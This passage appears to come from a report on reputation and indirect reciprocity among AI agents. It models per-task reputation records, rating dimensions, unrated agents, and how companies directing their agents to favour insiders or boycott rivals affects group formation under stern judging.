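In most of the models, agents rate everyone either good or bad, but the systems proposed for AI agents are more detailed. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests keeping a separate record for each kind of work and giving thorough checks more weight than superficial ones. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, all checked by automated tests. Another has completed only 50, but has also done 30 security audits that human experts reviewed. A single score would favour the first agent for a security audit, while separate records would favour the second. Chishti and colleagues have not yet measured how well this works.

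Keeping a separate reputation record for each kind of work would make complete splits rarer. Suppose agents keep three records, and stern judging splits the population into two equal groups independently for each kind of work. One eighth of all pairs would then be opponents in all three, one eighth would be allies in all three, and the remaining three quarters would cooperate on some tasks but not on others. The total amount of help would be the same as with a single record, but an agent that cannot find a debugger in its own group may still be on good terms with an auditor from the other group. Each record would also fill more slowly, because only a third of all acts would count towards it.

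What the ratings measure may matter even more. Cairn's seven dimensions include accuracy, speed, cost and safety, but none covers whom an agent has served or refused, so an agent's rating does not fall when it does good work for a badly rated customer. In this way, ratings of service quality resemble image scoring, under which exclusive groups do not last among agents that see every act. Exclusive groups therefore seem less likely to form under today's rating systems than among agents that explicitly judge one another's choice of partners. That could change if services began to rate agents by whom they do business with. Xiong and colleagues list "counterparty" among the common feedback tags on Base, although the tag alone does not show what reviewers meant by it.

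An AI agent may also have no opinion of another agent, since no agent can keep a record of half a million others. Most of the models do not allow this. Chard and colleagues treat an unrated agent as unknown rather than average, and leave the user to decide what to do. If agents refuse everyone they don't know, they will deal only with existing partners, and closed circles can form even when no agent has a bad opinion of another.

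### Agents that follow orders

A donor in the models weighs its own costs and benefits. An AI agent acts for an owner that may run many agents, and this alone can create groups. With a benefit of *b* = 10 and a cost of *c* = 5, a company gains 5 when one of its agents helps another, but loses 5 when the agent helps an outsider, unless a good reputation earns the loss back. Companies therefore have a reason to let their agents help one another unconditionally and be selective with everyone else, whatever the assessment rule.

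Ordering agents to refuse help to particular others is riskier. Suppose a united population uses stern judging, everyone sees every act, and one company forbids its agents to help those of a rival that runs 20% of the population. Each refusal gives the donor a bad reputation with everyone until its next turn as donor. The company's agents thus have a bad reputation 20% of the time and lose 2 per turn as recipient, while the refusals save them only 1 per turn as donor. The boycott does not split the other agents, because they all see each refusal and judge it the same way.

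In a divided population, nobody in the company's own group would object to its agents refusing a rival from the other group, since stern judges would refuse the rival's agents anyway. An order to help everyone would work less well. Whenever the company's agents helped an outsider, their own group would rate them bad, and under stern judging their help would only perpetuate the division. One generous company could not reunite the population, however many requests its agents accepted.
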